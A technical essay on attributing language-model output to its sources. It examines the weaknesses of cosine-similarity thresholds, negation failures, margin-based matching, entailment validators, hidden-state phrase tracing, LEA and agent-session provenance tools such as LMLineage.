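Encoders differ greatly in the scores they give to unrelated text. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared several encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Pairs rated 0.2 or less have at most a topic in common. Most of the encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. E5 was no worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones, since the correlation with the human ratings was between 0.84 and 0.89 for all eight of the newer encoders. The Guardrails default, a cosine of 0.20, would accept nearly all of these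 unrelated pairs with any of the encoders, and even the stricter 0.70 would accept many with E5.

An encoder can do well in contrastive training even if all its scores lie in a narrow range near 1. The InfoNCE loss, like the softmax shares, stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. With a small temperature τ, small differences in score are enough to separate the true partner from wrong candidates. At τ = 0.01, a true partner that scores 0.05 higher than a wrong candidate gets exp(5), or about 148, times the candidate's weight.

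The vectors cluster around one direction. Two unrelated texts with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If every text also has a third coordinate of 2, these vectors become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.80. Identical texts still score 1, so the range from unrelated to identical is now only 0.80 to 1.

Language models that rate similarity have the same problem. Namuduri and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o the same instruction to rate pairs from 0 to 100, but the best thresholds were about 65 for GPT-4o-mini and 77 for GPT-4o.

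Segment length also affects the scores. Suppose a source chunk contains three sentences whose vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles, and the chunk's vector is their average. An output sentence that copies one of them exactly has a cosine of 1 with that sentence but only 1/√3, or 0.58, with the chunk. The loss is smaller when the vectors are closer together. If the three sentences have cosines of 0.80 with one another, the exact copy scores 0.93 with the chunk. Real encoders do not simply average sentences, but a threshold tuned on single sentences will probably be too strict for longer chunks. The documentation for a related Guardrails validator gives a default of five sentences per chunk. If the litter-box example used the same setting, that could explain why the advice about a quiet spot failed.

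Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make the more basic objection that training can leave the cosine itself undetermined. They study simple recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Dividing every film's second coordinate by ten and multiplying every user's by ten leaves the dot products between users and films unchanged, and so the predictions too. But the films' vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine rises to 0.98.

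Whether training permits this rescaling depends on how it penalises large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item tables, all such rescalings are equally good under the training objective. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that gives every item a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the cosines are unique, though not necessarily the most meaningful ones. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

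Bouhsine replies that the freedom to rescale disappears if training keeps every item vector at length 1. Normalising the vectors afterwards is too late, because training has already fixed an arbitrary scaling. The proof overlooks a special case: at length 1, the two films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and a rescaling can move them to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both keep their length, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of films pointing in varied directions, no single rescaling would preserve every length, so the conclusion should hold in practice.

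The reply applies to much of current practice, since contrastive losses usually work on normalised vectors. It applies less well to the version of Sentence-BERT trained on entailment labels, because the layer that predicts the label could compensate for a rescaling of the embeddings. Even when a cosine is unique, it may not be comparable across encoders. The E5 encoders, for example, are trained contrastively and still give unrelated sentences scores of 0.6 or more.

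### Comparing a score with its rivals

The order of the scores is more reliable than their size, so a rule can compare a pair with the alternatives to see whether it stands out. The simplest such rule is mutual best match, which keeps a pair only if each segment is the other's nearest neighbour. In a related rule, QUDsim requires the similarity of two passages to exceed the threshold in both directions.

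Suppose the museum summary, which has sentences on visitors and the roof, also includes an invented sentence about a national prize. The prize sentence is closest to source 1, on the visitor count, at 0.61. But source 1 is closest to the summary sentence on visitors, at 0.91, so mutual best match rejects the prize sentence without any threshold. It also loses a correct link, because the roof sentence draws on both the source passage about donors and the one about repair costs, and mutual best match can keep only one of them.

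Artetxe and Schwenk (2019), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, developed a more flexible rule for finding translated sentence pairs in large collections. It divides the cosine of a pair by the average cosine that the two segments have with their nearest neighbours:

$$\text{margin}(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\bar c_k(x)+\bar c_k(y)\right)}$$

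Here $\bar c_k(x)$ is the mean cosine between *x* and its *k* nearest segments on the other side, and $\bar c_k(y)$ is the same for *y*. A generic sentence that lies fairly close to everything has a high average, which lowers its margin. With *k* = 2, the museum's invented scores give these results:

| Summary sentence | Source sentence | Cosine | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1 (visitors) | 0.91 | 1.10 |
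| Roof | 3 (roof) | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Roof | 2 (donors) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Visitors | 2 (donors) | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Prize (invented) | 1 (visitors) | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The margin for the roof and the donors is 1.003 before rounding, so a cut-off at 1 keeps exactly the three correct links. A plain cosine threshold of 0.80 would do the same here, but it would fail on an encoder with a different range of scores. The cut-off at 1 is more reliable because a margin exceeds 1 whenever the pair's cosine is above the average of its neighbours, and this stays true if an encoder raises all its scores by the same amount or shrinks them by the same factor. With other cut-offs, such as 1.05, raising all the scores can change which pairs match.

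Relative rules, however, need other sentences for comparison. If the prize sentence were the whole summary, it would be source 1's best match by default, so mutual best match would link the two, and the margin would rise from 0.90 to 1.06. Repetition in the sources causes the opposite problem. If the report stated the visitor count twice in the same words, the margin of the correct link would fall from 1.10 to 1.06, the same as that of the invented prize sentence on its own. The litter-box sources repeat whole passages, as scraped web pages often do. A relative rule for checking answers therefore still needs a minimum score, which is difficult to choose.

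### Wrong matches with high scores

A threshold can separate good matches from bad ones only if the good ones score higher, and in an example from Cao they mostly do not. People rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Cao then negated the first sentence and measured both pairs with nine encoders, five of which appear here.

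| Encoder | Sentence and paraphrase | Sentence and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The negation scored higher than the paraphrase on eight of the nine encoders and tied with it on the ninth. Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase therefore also accepts the negation. A relative rule does no better, because the negation is the nearest neighbour.

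Cao repeated the test on many sentences. For close paraphrases, which people had rated at least 0.8, the eight newer encoders ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For looser paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they ranked the negation higher 52% of the time. The looser pairs are more like the matching task, since a summary usually leaves out or changes some details of its source.

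Other tests also show that encoders can fail to separate a statement from its negation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the encoder gte-large-en-v1.5 gave a reference answer and its negation a similarity second only to that between the reference answer and a model's conclusion. A harder test in Cao's study offers three candidate paraphrases that mix negations with antonyms. The eight encoders averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. Larger encoders did not always do better. Of three encoders built on large language models, one with 7 billion parameters reached 82%, but another of the same size reached 59% and a smaller one 55%.

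These figures are about negation, but changing who did what to whom can also leave nearly all the words in place. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test an encoder on such changes. Its program turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, alters the graph and writes a new sentence from it. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The encoder should place the original closer to a true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered sentence, even though the paraphrase shares fewer of its words. Other alterations add a negation, substitute an antonym, replace a word with a more general one or delete a detail. Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that an entailment model classified as contradictory with over 90% confidence, which left about 13,000 test cases. Two people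 checked 200 of them and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98%.

Numbers pose a similar difficulty. Two sentences might differ only in giving a visitor count as 48,213 or 84,213, and the swapped digits may matter more to the reader than any rewording. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examines how large encoders, including those built on Qwen and Mistral models, handle numbers within whole sentences. A matching program can avoid relying on the encoder for this by extracting the figures and names from both segments and comparing them directly, though this produces some false alarms when one text rounds a number or shortens a name.

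Cao proposes a way to handle negation without retraining the encoder. A cosine is a sum of contributions from the individual coordinates, so one can measure which coordinates contribute more for paraphrases than for negations and give those more weight. Weights learned from 200 examples raised the average on the three-candidate test from 59% to 74%, and 1,000 examples brought it to 75%, which still leaves one answer in four wrong. Cao notes that retraining an encoder on negation may make it worse at tasks such as retrieval. Reweighting avoids this risk because a program can still search with the original vectors and apply the weights only when it compares meanings.

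A threshold that works on synthetic hallucinations may fail badly on real ones, according to *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025). Sinha set thresholds by conformal prediction, using about 600 calibration examples. This method chooses a cut-off that should catch a chosen share of hallucinations if new cases resemble the calibration cases. On synthetic hallucinations, it caught 94% and flagged no faithful answers. On hallucinations that language models had produced, embedding-based checks wrongly flagged 100% of the faithful answers in one collection, 88% in another and 50% in a third. The encoders included OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

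The ten labelled pairs show how this can happen. To reject all five false matches, the threshold must lie above 0.88, where it also rejects three of the five true ones. A few plausible errors with high scores are enough to force the threshold above the scores of most correct text. Sinha's figures depend on requiring the checker to catch nearly every hallucination, and a more lenient target would produce fewer false alarms. The scores may still be informative, but the figures suggest that success on synthetic errors is a poor guide to how a checker will behave in use.

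### Adding an entailment model

Guardrails AI also offers *Provenance NLI*, a validator that first finds the source chunks nearest to each answer chunk, as before. It then uses an entailment model to predict whether those chunks support the answer chunk. Entailment models are trained on contradictions as well as paraphrases, so the model may reject a negated sentence that the encoder ranks first.

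But the entailment model still receives only the text selected by embedding similarity, which by default is a single chunk. If one page of a report denies a claim in nearly the same words and another supports it in different words, the denial will probably be selected, and the validator will reject a claim that has a good source. One chunk is also too few for a claim that combines two sources, like the museum's roof sentence. Raising the number of chunks would help with both problems, provided that the program gives them to the entailment model together when a claim needs more than one.

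The entailment step has its own threshold, a default minimum confidence of 0.3. This is lower than the score of about 0.33 that a model would give each of support, contradiction and neutrality if it could not distinguish between them. If the validator checks only the support score, a claim that scores 0.35 for support and 0.45 for contradiction would pass. The step also has a length limit of 256 tokens, so a long chunk may lose its end, and perhaps the evidence with it.

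Guardrails AI gives no error rates alongside these settings. An entailment model sometimes did worse than embeddings in the tests by Ding and colleagues and by B and colleagues.

A third Guardrails validator uses a general language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the demonstration, to judge whether the retrieved chunks support each sentence. It removed everything from the same two litter-box answers, including the advice to put the box in a low-traffic area with two exits, which comes almost word for word from the sources. According to a warning in the log, the model had returned an invalid response, so the program counted the sentence as unsupported. Guardrails AI describes this validator's output as similar to that of the embedding version, although the embedding version kept four of the five sentences in the first answer.

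## Matching tokens through the model's own hidden states

A single vector for a whole sentence can hide an unsupported claim among supported ones, as probably happened with the advice not to punish the cat. Token matching gives every token its own vector, pairs each output token with the most similar source token, and averages or adds up the pairs' similarity scores.

BERTScore takes the average. For output tokens *A* and source tokens *D*, its precision is

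$$P=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{d\in D}\cos(a,d)$$

Its recall is the same average in the other direction, with each source token matched to its best output token, and the final score is the F1 of precision and recall. ColBERT, a search method, adds up the best scores for the tokens of a query instead of averaging them. For one output sentence, the sum and the average rank the sources identically. But the sum grows with the number of tokens in the sentence, so a threshold that suits a six-word sentence would be too lenient for a twenty-word one.

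The score depends on the direction of matching. Suppose the output is the false sentence "The museum reopened in May 2019" and the source is a press notice that reads "The museum did not reopen in May 2019". All six output words have close matches in the notice, with invented best scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, so the precision, which is their average, is 0.97. The word "not" doesn't affect the precision because it isn't the best match for any output word. If the notice's words are matched to the output instead, "did" and "not" have only poor matches, with scores of, say, 0.55 and 0.50, and the average falls to 0.86. That is still a small drop for a source that contradicts the output.

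In a long report, the best matches for "museum", "May" and "2019" might be on three different pages. A method for locating a source therefore has to turn the matched tokens into one continuous passage.

### Tracing copied phrases

BERTScore and ColBERT use an encoder that processes the two texts separately. In *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) took the vectors from a language model that had both texts in its prompt. A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at each layer. In most current models, the state at layer 0 depends only on the token itself. Later layers add information from the preceding text, so the state of "May" comes to reflect what happened in May.

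Phukan and colleagues had noticed that models often answer questions about a document by copying phrases from it and joining them with "glue text" of their own. Their method separates the two and then locates the copied phrases:

1. Put the document, the question and the finished answer into one prompt, run the model over it once, and keep the hidden states from one layer.
2. Compare every answer token with every document token. An answer token counts as copied if its best cosine is above a threshold, and as glue otherwise.
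3. Average the states of the tokens in a copied phrase, and find the document tokens closest to that average. These are the anchors.
4. Try windows of text around each anchor, up to a maximum length, and average the states in each window. The window closest to the phrase's average is the source.

The method needs no extra training and doesn't require dividing the document into passages in advance. The search can still be large, because with a maximum length of 30 tokens, 465 windows contain a given anchor.

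Early layers are good at recognising the same words but poor at choosing between several occurrences of them. In the larger models, early layers were best both at finding copied tokens and at locating their source, and layer 0 scored highest at locating the source. Phukan and colleagues nevertheless excluded layer 0 when choosing a layer for locating sources, because it favours exact string matches and cannot use context. When the same phrase occurred in several passages, early layers did worse than picking one of the occurrences at random. Middle layers did best on these cases for Llama-70B and Mistral-7B, and later layers did best for Llama-7B and the small OPT-350M.

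Phukan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. QuoteSum contains answers that people wrote by combining phrases from a few short passages. Verifiability-Granular contains answers from commercial search engines, with an average of 69 passages for each answer. On QuoteSum, the hidden states identified copied tokens with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4, which was asked to mark the copied phrases. On the search-engine answers, the scores were 0.84 and 0.79, but this lead means little because the method got its best F1 by marking practically every token as copied. Its recall was 0.99 and its precision was 0.73, slightly below GPT-4's precision of 0.76.

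The results are more convincing for locating phrases, where the method is given a phrase already marked as copied and has to identify the passage it came from.

| Method | QuoteSum | QuoteSum, paraphrased | Search-engine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| Hidden states, Llama-7B | 87.5% | 85.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4, by prompting | 90.6% | not tested | 62.1% |
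| MonoT5 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 67.4% |
| BM25 | 75.7% | 74.0% | 68.2% |

BM25 is a standard search formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. MonoT5 is a cross-encoder trained to rank passages. With about three passages to choose from, matching with hidden states does only as well as GPT-4. With 69 passages, it beats GPT-4 by over 15 percentage points, and even BM25 does better than GPT-4. People scored 92% on this set, considerably higher than the hidden-state method.

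The paraphrased column is weak evidence of how well these methods handle paraphrase. GPT-4 reworded the copied phrases but was told to leave names and other entities unchanged. BM25, which matches only shared words, lost less than two points, so the remaining words must have been enough to identify most passages. Phukan and colleagues themselves conclude that the rewording was not difficult enough to reveal much. MonoT5, which does not use the answering model's hidden states, scored highest on this set.

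### Letting the reader choose the phrase

A sentence often makes several claims, and a reader may doubt only one. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight that claim, then searches for the source text that supports it. In the paper's example, an answer about labelling genetically modified food includes the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". GPT-4o first rewrites the highlighted words to make sense alone, replacing "they" with "consumers". *LAQuer* also adds the words that supply the missing context to the highlight, so the search covers them too.

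Hirsch and colleagues compared two ways of finding the source of a claim. In one, they gave GPT-4o the claim and the sources and had it copy out the supporting passages. In the other, they used their own version of Phukan and colleagues' method with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested both on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. To imitate readers, they had GPT-4o break each output into small facts and sampled ten of them. An entailment model then judged whether the located text supported each fact.

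The outputs came from three writing methods. Plain generation produces no citations, ALCE has the model cite whole documents as it writes, and Attribute First has it select source passages before writing each sentence. With ALCE and Attribute First, the search can start from the text already cited. Each cell below gives the percentage of facts supported, first with the facts as worded in the output and then with them rewritten to stand alone.

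| Output | Prompting GPT-4o | Hidden states, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, plain | 62.5 / 49.7 | 18.0 / 13.1 |
| Summaries, ALCE | 55.8 / 44.3 | 15.5 / 10.2 |
| Summaries, Attribute First | 71.5 / 42.4 | 28.6 / 13.2 |
| Long answers, plain | 65.1 / 65.4 | 19.0 / 18.0 |
| Long answers, ALCE | 56.8 / 52.8 | 13.0 / 12.8 |
| Long answers, Attribute First | 83.0 / 69.6 | 46.6 / 37.8 |

Prompting does better in every comparison, usually by a factor of three or more. For plain summaries, it returned 32 content words on average and hidden-state matching returned 28, out of about 1,680 in the full documents, so its advantage doesn't come from quoting more. The program returned all the documents if GPT-4o repeatedly failed to copy a real passage, but with an average of 32 words, this can have happened in at most about 2% of cases.

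These figures differ sharply from the 90% accuracy because the two tests measure different things. Phukan and colleagues gave credit for identifying the right passage, and the phrases they tested were copied from the source. Hirsch and colleagues required the located words themselves to support the claim, and the output may have reworded that claim or assembled it from several places. A method that returns the single best window for each phrase is poorly suited to finding such support.

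The settings may also have hurt the results. Hirsch and colleagues took a threshold of 0.7 and layer 5 from the earlier paper, where these settings had worked best for finding copied tokens in other models. Layer 5 is an early layer, and early layers did worse than chance at choosing between several occurrences of a phrase. The comparison is also between GPT-4o and a much smaller model. It shows that this version of hidden-state matching works badly on free-form text, but a better choice of layer might narrow the gap.

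One of the paper's examples shows how the matches go wrong. The output sentence says that the coming Supreme Court term will address several contentious issues. Matching by hidden states correctly linked it to a source sentence on the start of the court's new term, and also linked it to one on abortion litigation. A third match was a sentence saying that Lois Lerner, a former tax official, should have lost her job sooner.

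The prompting scores may be somewhat too high. Hirsch and colleagues checked 20 examples of each task by hand and found support for 39% of the stand-alone facts in plain summaries, compared with 50% using the entailment model. For the long answers, they found support for 60% by hand, compared with 65% using the model. They did not check the hidden-state results by hand.

### Dividing an answer between the prompt and the model

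In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) try to measure how much of an answer comes from retrieved text and how much from the model's prior knowledge. Their users are security analysts who ask about newly disclosed software vulnerabilities, which may not appear in the model's training data. In the first version of the paper, Fayyazi and colleagues called the result a "percentage of influence".

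Despite its name, LEA uses linear independence rather than cosine similarity. A vector is linearly independent of others if it cannot be built exactly from them. Suppose the question contains tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An answer token with the vector (2, 3, 0) is dependent, because it is twice the first plus three times the second. A token with the vector (0, 0, 1) is independent, because no combination of the two produces it, so adding it to their matrix raises the rank.

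LEA applies this test to every answer token at layer 0, once against the question alone and once against the question plus the retrieved text. Let δ be 1 if the token is independent in the first test and 0 if not, and let δ′ be the same for the second. For an answer of *L* tokens, each share is

$$A^{(m,m')}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[\delta_i=m,\ \delta'_i=m']$$

- The share for prior knowledge is *A*(1,1), the tokens that are independent in both tests.
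- The share for retrieved text is *A*(1,0), the tokens that become dependent once the retrieved text is added.
- The share for the question is *A*(0,0), the tokens that are dependent from the start.

For one vulnerability from 2025, the result was 26% prior knowledge, 61% retrieved text and 13% question.

This is nearly a count of shared words. Fayyazi and colleagues describe layer 0 as containing each token's position, but the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models they tested add position information later, so every occurrence of a token has the same vector at layer 0. These vectors have thousands of coordinates, and combining the vectors of a few hundred different tokens will almost never produce another token's vector exactly. In practice, a token is therefore dependent if the same token already occurs in the text. The paper's measurements fit this. At layer 0 the rank was only 45% to 68% of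 the number of tokens, as one would expect with many repeated words. In the later layers, where context makes each occurrence different, it was 100%.

LEA therefore can't recognise "XSS" and "Cross-Site Scripting" as the same thing. The two terms consist of different tokens, so an answer that uses one gets no credit for a source that uses the other. Fayyazi and colleagues designed LEA partly to catch such matches, which token probabilities may miss.

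One test used a flaw in a WordPress email plugin. Without any retrieved text, Gemma-3-27B invented a flaw in a different product, VMware ESXi. LEA compared this answer with the correct description, which the model had not seen, and attributed 18% of the answer to it. Both texts mention unauthenticated attackers, for instance. When the prompt contained the description of another plugin's flaw, the model followed it and gave a wrong answer. LEA also compared this answer with the correct description and gave it the same shares as the invented one, including 73% for prior knowledge, although much of it clearly came from the prompt.

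LEA may still be useful for flagging suspicious answers. The answer written from the correct description scored 55% for retrieved text, and across 500 vulnerabilities LEA distinguished between answers written with no retrieval, generic retrieval and valid retrieval with over 95% accuracy on the larger models. An analyst who trusts the description can reasonably suspect an answer that shares little with it. A plain count of shared words would probably flag the same answers, and neither method can show what the model knew beforehand.

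One of the paper's filters comes closer to measuring whether the model used the retrieved text. It keeps only tokens whose probability rises when that text is in the prompt. In one answer, the probability of "exploits" was 0.001 without the text and 0.770 with it. This is a small ablation, which compares the model's output with and without a source. It shows that the source affected the output, which comparing vectors can't establish.

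### What closeness between hidden states means

Phukan and colleagues propose that models have an "inherent awareness" of the document parts they use, and that hidden states probably capture it. Hidden states have an advantage over a separate encoder because they belong to a particular model, and the states of the answer tokens depend on the document that precedes them. Two models that write the same sentence can therefore have different states for it.

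The experiments show that the models' hidden states are good for matching an answer to a document, but they do not test whether the states reveal how the answer was produced. People wrote the QuoteSum answers, and commercial search engines wrote the others. Llama, Mistral and Yi only processed the finished text, so their states cannot record how the words were chosen.

If the same model did write the answer, the states are the ones it computed while writing. But the method compares each token's own state, which the model computes only after choosing that token. The model chooses the token using the state of the token before it. A close match for "May" therefore can't be what made the model choose "May", though the state of "May" may affect the words that follow.

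Two states can also be close without any information having passed between them. Each layer adds its result to the state from the layer before, so a token's starting vector remains part of the sum. Suppose "May" starts as (3, 0, 0), and its context adds (0, 1, 0) in the document and (0, 0, 1) in the answer. The contexts have nothing in common, yet the cosine between (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) is 0.9. Real models change the vectors far more than this, but sharing a starting vector still raises the similarity of repeated words a lot.

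Using more context would not necessarily help. In the museum case, the model took "May 2019" from the council minutes but misread it as the reopening date. The travel blog does give May 2019 as the reopening date, so a layer that represents context well would probably match the answer to the blog, even though the model did not use it.

Hidden states may still contain information that cosine similarity misses about whether the model used a passage. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a linear classifier on hidden states to predict whether an answer came mainly from the prompt or from the model's weights, and report that it does so reliably. Unlike cosine similarity, the classifier learns from examples which directions in the vectors matter for this prediction.

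### Tracing facts to training documents

It is hard to check a claim that a model used a particular source when nobody knows the true source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by training a model on invented facts, so they know which documents taught each fact. However, they study training documents rather than documents in a prompt.

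In one task, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same made-up value. In the other, each fact is a sorting rule, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the "Birch" queue. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 50 facts at a time, with 1 to 50 documents for each, and then asked the model about them in wording the documents did not use. For example, a query about luggage mentions a valise where the documents mention suitcases. A second version of the function task adds distractors, which are one-line statements that have the same form as the query and contain the right value but concern a different function.

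Each method ranks all the training documents for a query. If *N* documents teach the fact, Recall@N is the share of them that appear in the top *N*. RepSim, the method based on hidden states, ranks documents by the cosine similarity between the final-layer state of each document's last token and that of the query's last token. EK-FAC uses gradients to estimate how much each training document affected the answer.

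| Task | BM25 | RepSim | EK-FAC | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Sorting rules | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The figures are averages over different values of *N*. With distractors, RepSim ranked essentially every true document below the distractors written for the same query. It was matching on the form of the sentence, and the distractors also had the right form.

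BM25 did so well partly because each function has a unique name and the sorting documents share their property words with the query. Yu and colleagues point this out and call for tests in which shared words are a less reliable clue. The distractors may also have affected the answers, since they trained the model to produce the right value after exactly this wording. The benchmark counts the distractors as wrong because they do not teach the fact.

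RepSim is also a much cruder method than the one by Phukan and colleagues. It represents a document of some 250 tokens by the hidden state of its last token, at the layer most involved in predicting what comes next. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether matching token by token within a prompt works. EK-FAC's results suggest that scoring individual tokens can matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens and was obscured by averaging over the whole document. When they scored each document by its ten strongest tokens and changed the loss so that confidently predicted tokens kept their weight, EK-FAC's recall rose to 1.00 on both function tasks and 0.55 on the sorting rules.

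## Tracing the sentences of an AI agent's session

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over several turns, calling tools such as web search and reading the results. By the tenth turn, its prompt may contain the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's requests, web pages, tool results, notes saved to memory and the agent's own earlier answers. If the agent then deletes the wrong files, its operator may have to search all of this text for the reason. Companies that run agents often have access to the model only through an online service, so they cannot inspect its hidden states.

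*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Lenovo's security laboratory that links every sentence an agent writes to one of these sources. A plugin for OpenClaw, an agent framework, copies each event of the session to a server, which works out the links while the agent carries on. Hou and colleagues want operators to be able to answer "which input sentences caused which output sentences?", and their method uses embedding similarity to do this.

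### How the program picks a source

For each output sentence *s*, the program goes through these steps:

1. Give every word in *s* and in each input document a vector, and compute the cosine of every pair of words.
2. In each document, search for the run of consecutive words, or window, that best matches *s*.
3. Embed *s* and each document's best window with a sentence encoder, and compute their cosine.
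4. Choose the document whose window has the highest cosine.
5. Assign that cosine to the document as its share of the confidence, and the remainder to "model knowledge".

The score for a window *w* in step 2 is

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t\in s}\max_{u\in w}\cos(t,u)\times\sqrt{\text{len}(w)}$$

The first factor is BERTScore's precision restricted to the window, which is the mean similarity between each word in the sentence and its best match in the window. The second factor increases with the window's length, and as printed it favors long windows too much. A six-word window with a mean similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9 × √6, or 2.20, while a 24-word window with a mean of only 0.5 scores 2.45. Adding words to a window can never lower the mean, so the whole document always scores highest. The program presumably limits the window's length, because the paper's estimate of the computation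 required is based on windows about as long as the sentence, but the paper gives no limit. Hou and colleagues plan to test other versions of the length factor.

The search tries several promising starting points and shifts the window at random until the score stops improving. The sentence encoder then has to compare only one window per document. The alternative, which Hou and colleagues call line-match, compares the output sentence with every input sentence, which can mean 1,000 to 6,000 comparisons for a web page.

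### Accuracy on single answers and longer sessions

Hou and colleagues built their test from ten questions in Chinese, on subjects such as office work and travel. Each question came with three real web pages and an answer from the model Qwen3.6-35B. The answers contained 71 sentences in total. A large language model proposed labels for each sentence, and a person reviewed them. The main label shows whether the sentence came primarily from the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. Two passes of labelling agreed completely on this label, but both used the same procedure, so they could have made the same mistakes.

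The instructions to the annotator describe the primary source as the "most influential" one. Nobody can see influence by reading, so the working rules go by where the content appears. A sentence counts as "web" if its content comes from a web page, and as "model" if the model put it together with no direct support in the input. The annotator would therefore probably label a fact "web" if it appears on one of the pages, even if the model had already learned it in training.

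The main results come from three other models that answered the same questions. Accuracy is the share of sentences for which the program chose the labelled type of source, and web recall is the share of sentences labelled "web" that it recognised.

| Model that wrote the answers | Sentences | Accuracy, window search | Accuracy, line-match | Web recall, window search | Web recall, line-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
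| gpt-4o-mini | 63 | 0.794 | 0.413 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 65 | 0.723 | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 70 | 0.657 | 0.571 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Window search averages 0.725 and line-match 0.497. Window search is also much faster, taking 12 to 15 seconds compared with 206 to 355 for line-match. But Hou and colleagues scored these answers against the labels for Qwen3.6-35B's 71 sentences. Other models write different sentences, and different numbers of them, and the paper does not explain how the labels were applied to those sentences.

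The measure is also lenient. There are only three possible answers, and "web" counts as correct even if the program picked the wrong page or the wrong passage on it. Hou and colleagues have not yet compared the windows with the passages that the annotator marked. They report that the best window had a higher cosine than its whole document for 84.5% of the 71 sentences. This is unsurprising, because the window was chosen for its similarity to the sentence. The figure also varied between 76% and 85% across runs before they fixed the random seed.

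Documents accumulate during an agent's session, so Hou and colleagues also joined the ten cases into longer sessions, using gpt-4o-mini's answers. Accuracy was 0.556 in sessions of 3 turns, 0.549 in sessions of 10 and 0.633 in sessions of 40. They describe this as stable, but the same model's answers scored 0.794 one case at a time, so most of the loss had already happened in the three-turn sessions. This may be because each sentence can now also be matched to earlier questions and pages, though they did not investigate the cause. They used a further 90 turns from newly collected sessions, whose sentences are unlabeled, only to measure speed and check that the program runs.

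### Why long documents attract false matches

Hou and colleagues explain line-match's poor accuracy by the multiple-comparisons problem: the more candidates a search considers, the likelier it is that one of them matches by accident. If each irrelevant sentence has a chance *p* of matching better than the true source, and the *n* irrelevant sentences are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

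$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.1%, a three-sentence user prompt has a 0.3% chance of producing a false match, while a 3,000-sentence web page has a 95% chance. Line-match picks the single best sentence from all the sources together, so it would usually pick one from the page even when the agent was only repeating the user's request.

Other researchers have measured this mechanism by changing the number of candidates while keeping the encoder and the queries fixed. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, searched for documents relevant to 300 scientific claims. The encoder BGE-M3 placed on average 93% of the relevant documents in its top five when each claim had 100 candidates, and 72% when it searched the full collection of 5,183 documents.

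*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) derives the formula for search engines and tests it on a much larger scale. One test used strings of random letters as the irrelevant candidates, so that none could be a good answer by luck. At least one string outranked the relevant passage for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings in the collection, and for 7.0% with 100 million. If every string had an independent and equal chance of outranking the relevant passage, the first figure would imply a false match for practically every query in the larger collection. Instead, the false matches seem to be concentrated in a minority of queries. The sentences of one web page are not independent either, since they share a topic and a style, so the 95% is probably too high for a real page.

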